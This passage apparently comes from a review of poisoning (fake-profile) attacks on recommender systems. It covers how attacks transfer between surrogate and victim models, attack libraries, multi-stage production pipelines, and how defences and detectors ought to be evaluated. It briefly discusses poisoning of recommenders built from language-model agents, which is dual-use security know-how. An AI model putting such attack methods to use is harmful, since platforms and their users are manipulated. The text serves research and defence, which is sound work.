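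| ShillingREC | Six in its published tests: random, average, bandwagon, love/hate, AUSH, RevAdv | MF, NeuMF, LightGCN, SGL | Published results for four attacks on all four victims |

The list of attacks for *RecAD* comes from its code repository, which omits WGAN even though the paper tests it. Wang, Gao and colleagues say ARLib has more than 15 attacks, slightly more than its repository lists.

ShillingREC comes closest to the grid that readers need, and it includes clean baselines. But its rows are attacks instead of surrogates, and the description of the test doesn't name the surrogate for RevAdv. Its results can show which victims an attack affected most, but not how much effect the attack lost because the surrogate and victim differed. All three libraries could support that comparison if researchers ran each attack with several surrogates and reported every surrogate-victim pair. People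 who add an attack to ARLib are already asked to declare whether it needs information from the recommender, so a similar entry for the surrogate would be a small addition.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to require cross-model results, though some recent papers include them. *C3H* (2026), which attacks recommenders that use language models and images, compares itself with 15 other attacks but uses only one main victim model and one other to test transfer. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, argue that one success rate can't describe a system's robustness. They studied recommenders in which language-model agents represent users and items, and list eight things that can change the result, including the attacker's position, the language model and the stage at which the researchers measure. They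 also repeated one attack with other language models and found that newer ones were harder to attack. They offer the list as advice and leave tests of statistical significance over repeated runs to future work.

### From a test to a real platform

A successful matched attack doesn't show that a platform with an unknown algorithm faces the same risk. The risk could be lower, because the attacker may guess the algorithm wrong or the platform may remove the fake accounts. It could also be higher, because the platform's model may be easier to poison, as ItemCF was on Gowalla. The matched result supports claims only about platforms whose model, training, data and filtering resemble those in the test.

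A failed transfer is weak evidence that a platform is safe. On CiaoDVD, random profiles, bandwagon and AUSH each reached the top-50 lists of at most 1.1 per cent of SGL's users, while RevAdv reached those of 41.3 per cent. An operator who ran SGL and had tested only the first three attacks would have thought the platform secure. *Towards Robust Recommendation* concludes that SGL is more robust than the other models, which fits the results for those three attacks much better than those for RevAdv.

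An attacker can also try several surrogates. Suppose that profiles tuned on any one of five surrogates have a 20 per cent chance of working on a platform. If the chances were independent, at least one of the five sets would work with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^5\approx 0.67$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because surrogates resemble one another and each attempt uses up accounts. Still, one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attacker who can make five would fail. An attacker who can observe the recommendations may not need a surrogate, as PoisonRec showed. A paper that reports a failed transfer should therefore state how many surrogates the attacker tried and whether the attacker could learn from the platform's responses.

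Production systems add another difficulty because many rank items in several stages. One model might pick a few hundred candidates from the whole catalogue, another might sort them, and further rules might remove or move items. An attack has to get its target through every stage. Suppose fake profiles raise the share of users for whom the target is a candidate from 5 to 15 per cent. If the sorting model puts the target in the top ten for 2 per cent of those users, its exposure rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If it does so for 60 per cent of them, exposure rises from 3 to 9 per cent. Testing only the candidate stage can't distinguish between these outcomes, and the fake profiles may also change the sorting model.

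It is unclear whether anyone has measured how much of a surrogate-tuned attack's effect remains in such a system. Wang, Ye and colleagues mention experiments that manipulated YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. These are evidence that real systems are vulnerable, but the paper gives no figures for transfer. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies a similarity-based algorithm that scores items by likes, which it describes as a well-documented component of real systems. Testing one such component is useful, but it doesn't measure what the complete system would show its users.

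### Matched attacks as a test for defenders

Platforms still have good reason to run matched attacks, because they know their own algorithms and shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance. Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot about a system. *The Like Trap*, for instance, cites descriptions of recommendation algorithms published by Pinterest and Twitter. A defender who tests only with mismatched surrogates may mistake the effect of the mismatch for robustness in the system.

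However, the matched attack isn't necessarily the strongest, as SharpAP's results on LightGCN showed. The best estimate of the worst case is therefore the largest gain that any tested attack achieves on the victim, although a better attack could exceed it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which concerns attacks on the inputs of trained models, warns that inconsistent testing can create a false sense of security. It introduces a benchmark that compares implementations of attacks to find those that best expose a model's weaknesses. Recommender researchers could use a similar benchmark for poisoning, since any defence looks good when it is tested only against weak attacks.

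Defence papers should also let the attacker adapt. One measure described in *Towards Robust Recommendation* gives the share of an attack's gain that a defence removes:

$$\text{RI}=1-\frac{\text{HR}_{\text{defence}}-\text{HR}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{HR}_{\text{attack}}-\text{HR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an attack raises the hit ratio from 5 to 9 per cent and a defence lowers it to 6, removing 75 per cent of the gain. If the attacker then retunes the profiles against the defended model and reaches 8 per cent, the defence removes only 25 per cent of the original gain. Reporting only the first result would greatly overstate the protection.

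*PACT* tests its defence against attacks retrained on the evaluated recommender, unseen attack strategies, and text from an unseen family of language models. For fake profiles, the equivalent tests would use a retuned attack, an unseen attack method and an unseen surrogate. A defence paper should also report results for the defended model without an attack, to show whether the defence harms ordinary recommendations or itself changes the target's exposure.

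Finally, researchers should measure both how many fake accounts a defence catches and what happens to the target item. In RecAD's tests of the attack AIA, one detector labelled every account as real. Its accuracy was 89.5 per cent only because that share of the accounts was real, and it caught no fake ones. In two attacks, the target items ranked higher after another detector, PCASelectUser, was applied. In one of those attacks, WGAN, only 17 per cent of the accounts it flagged were fake, so the harm may have come from removing real users.
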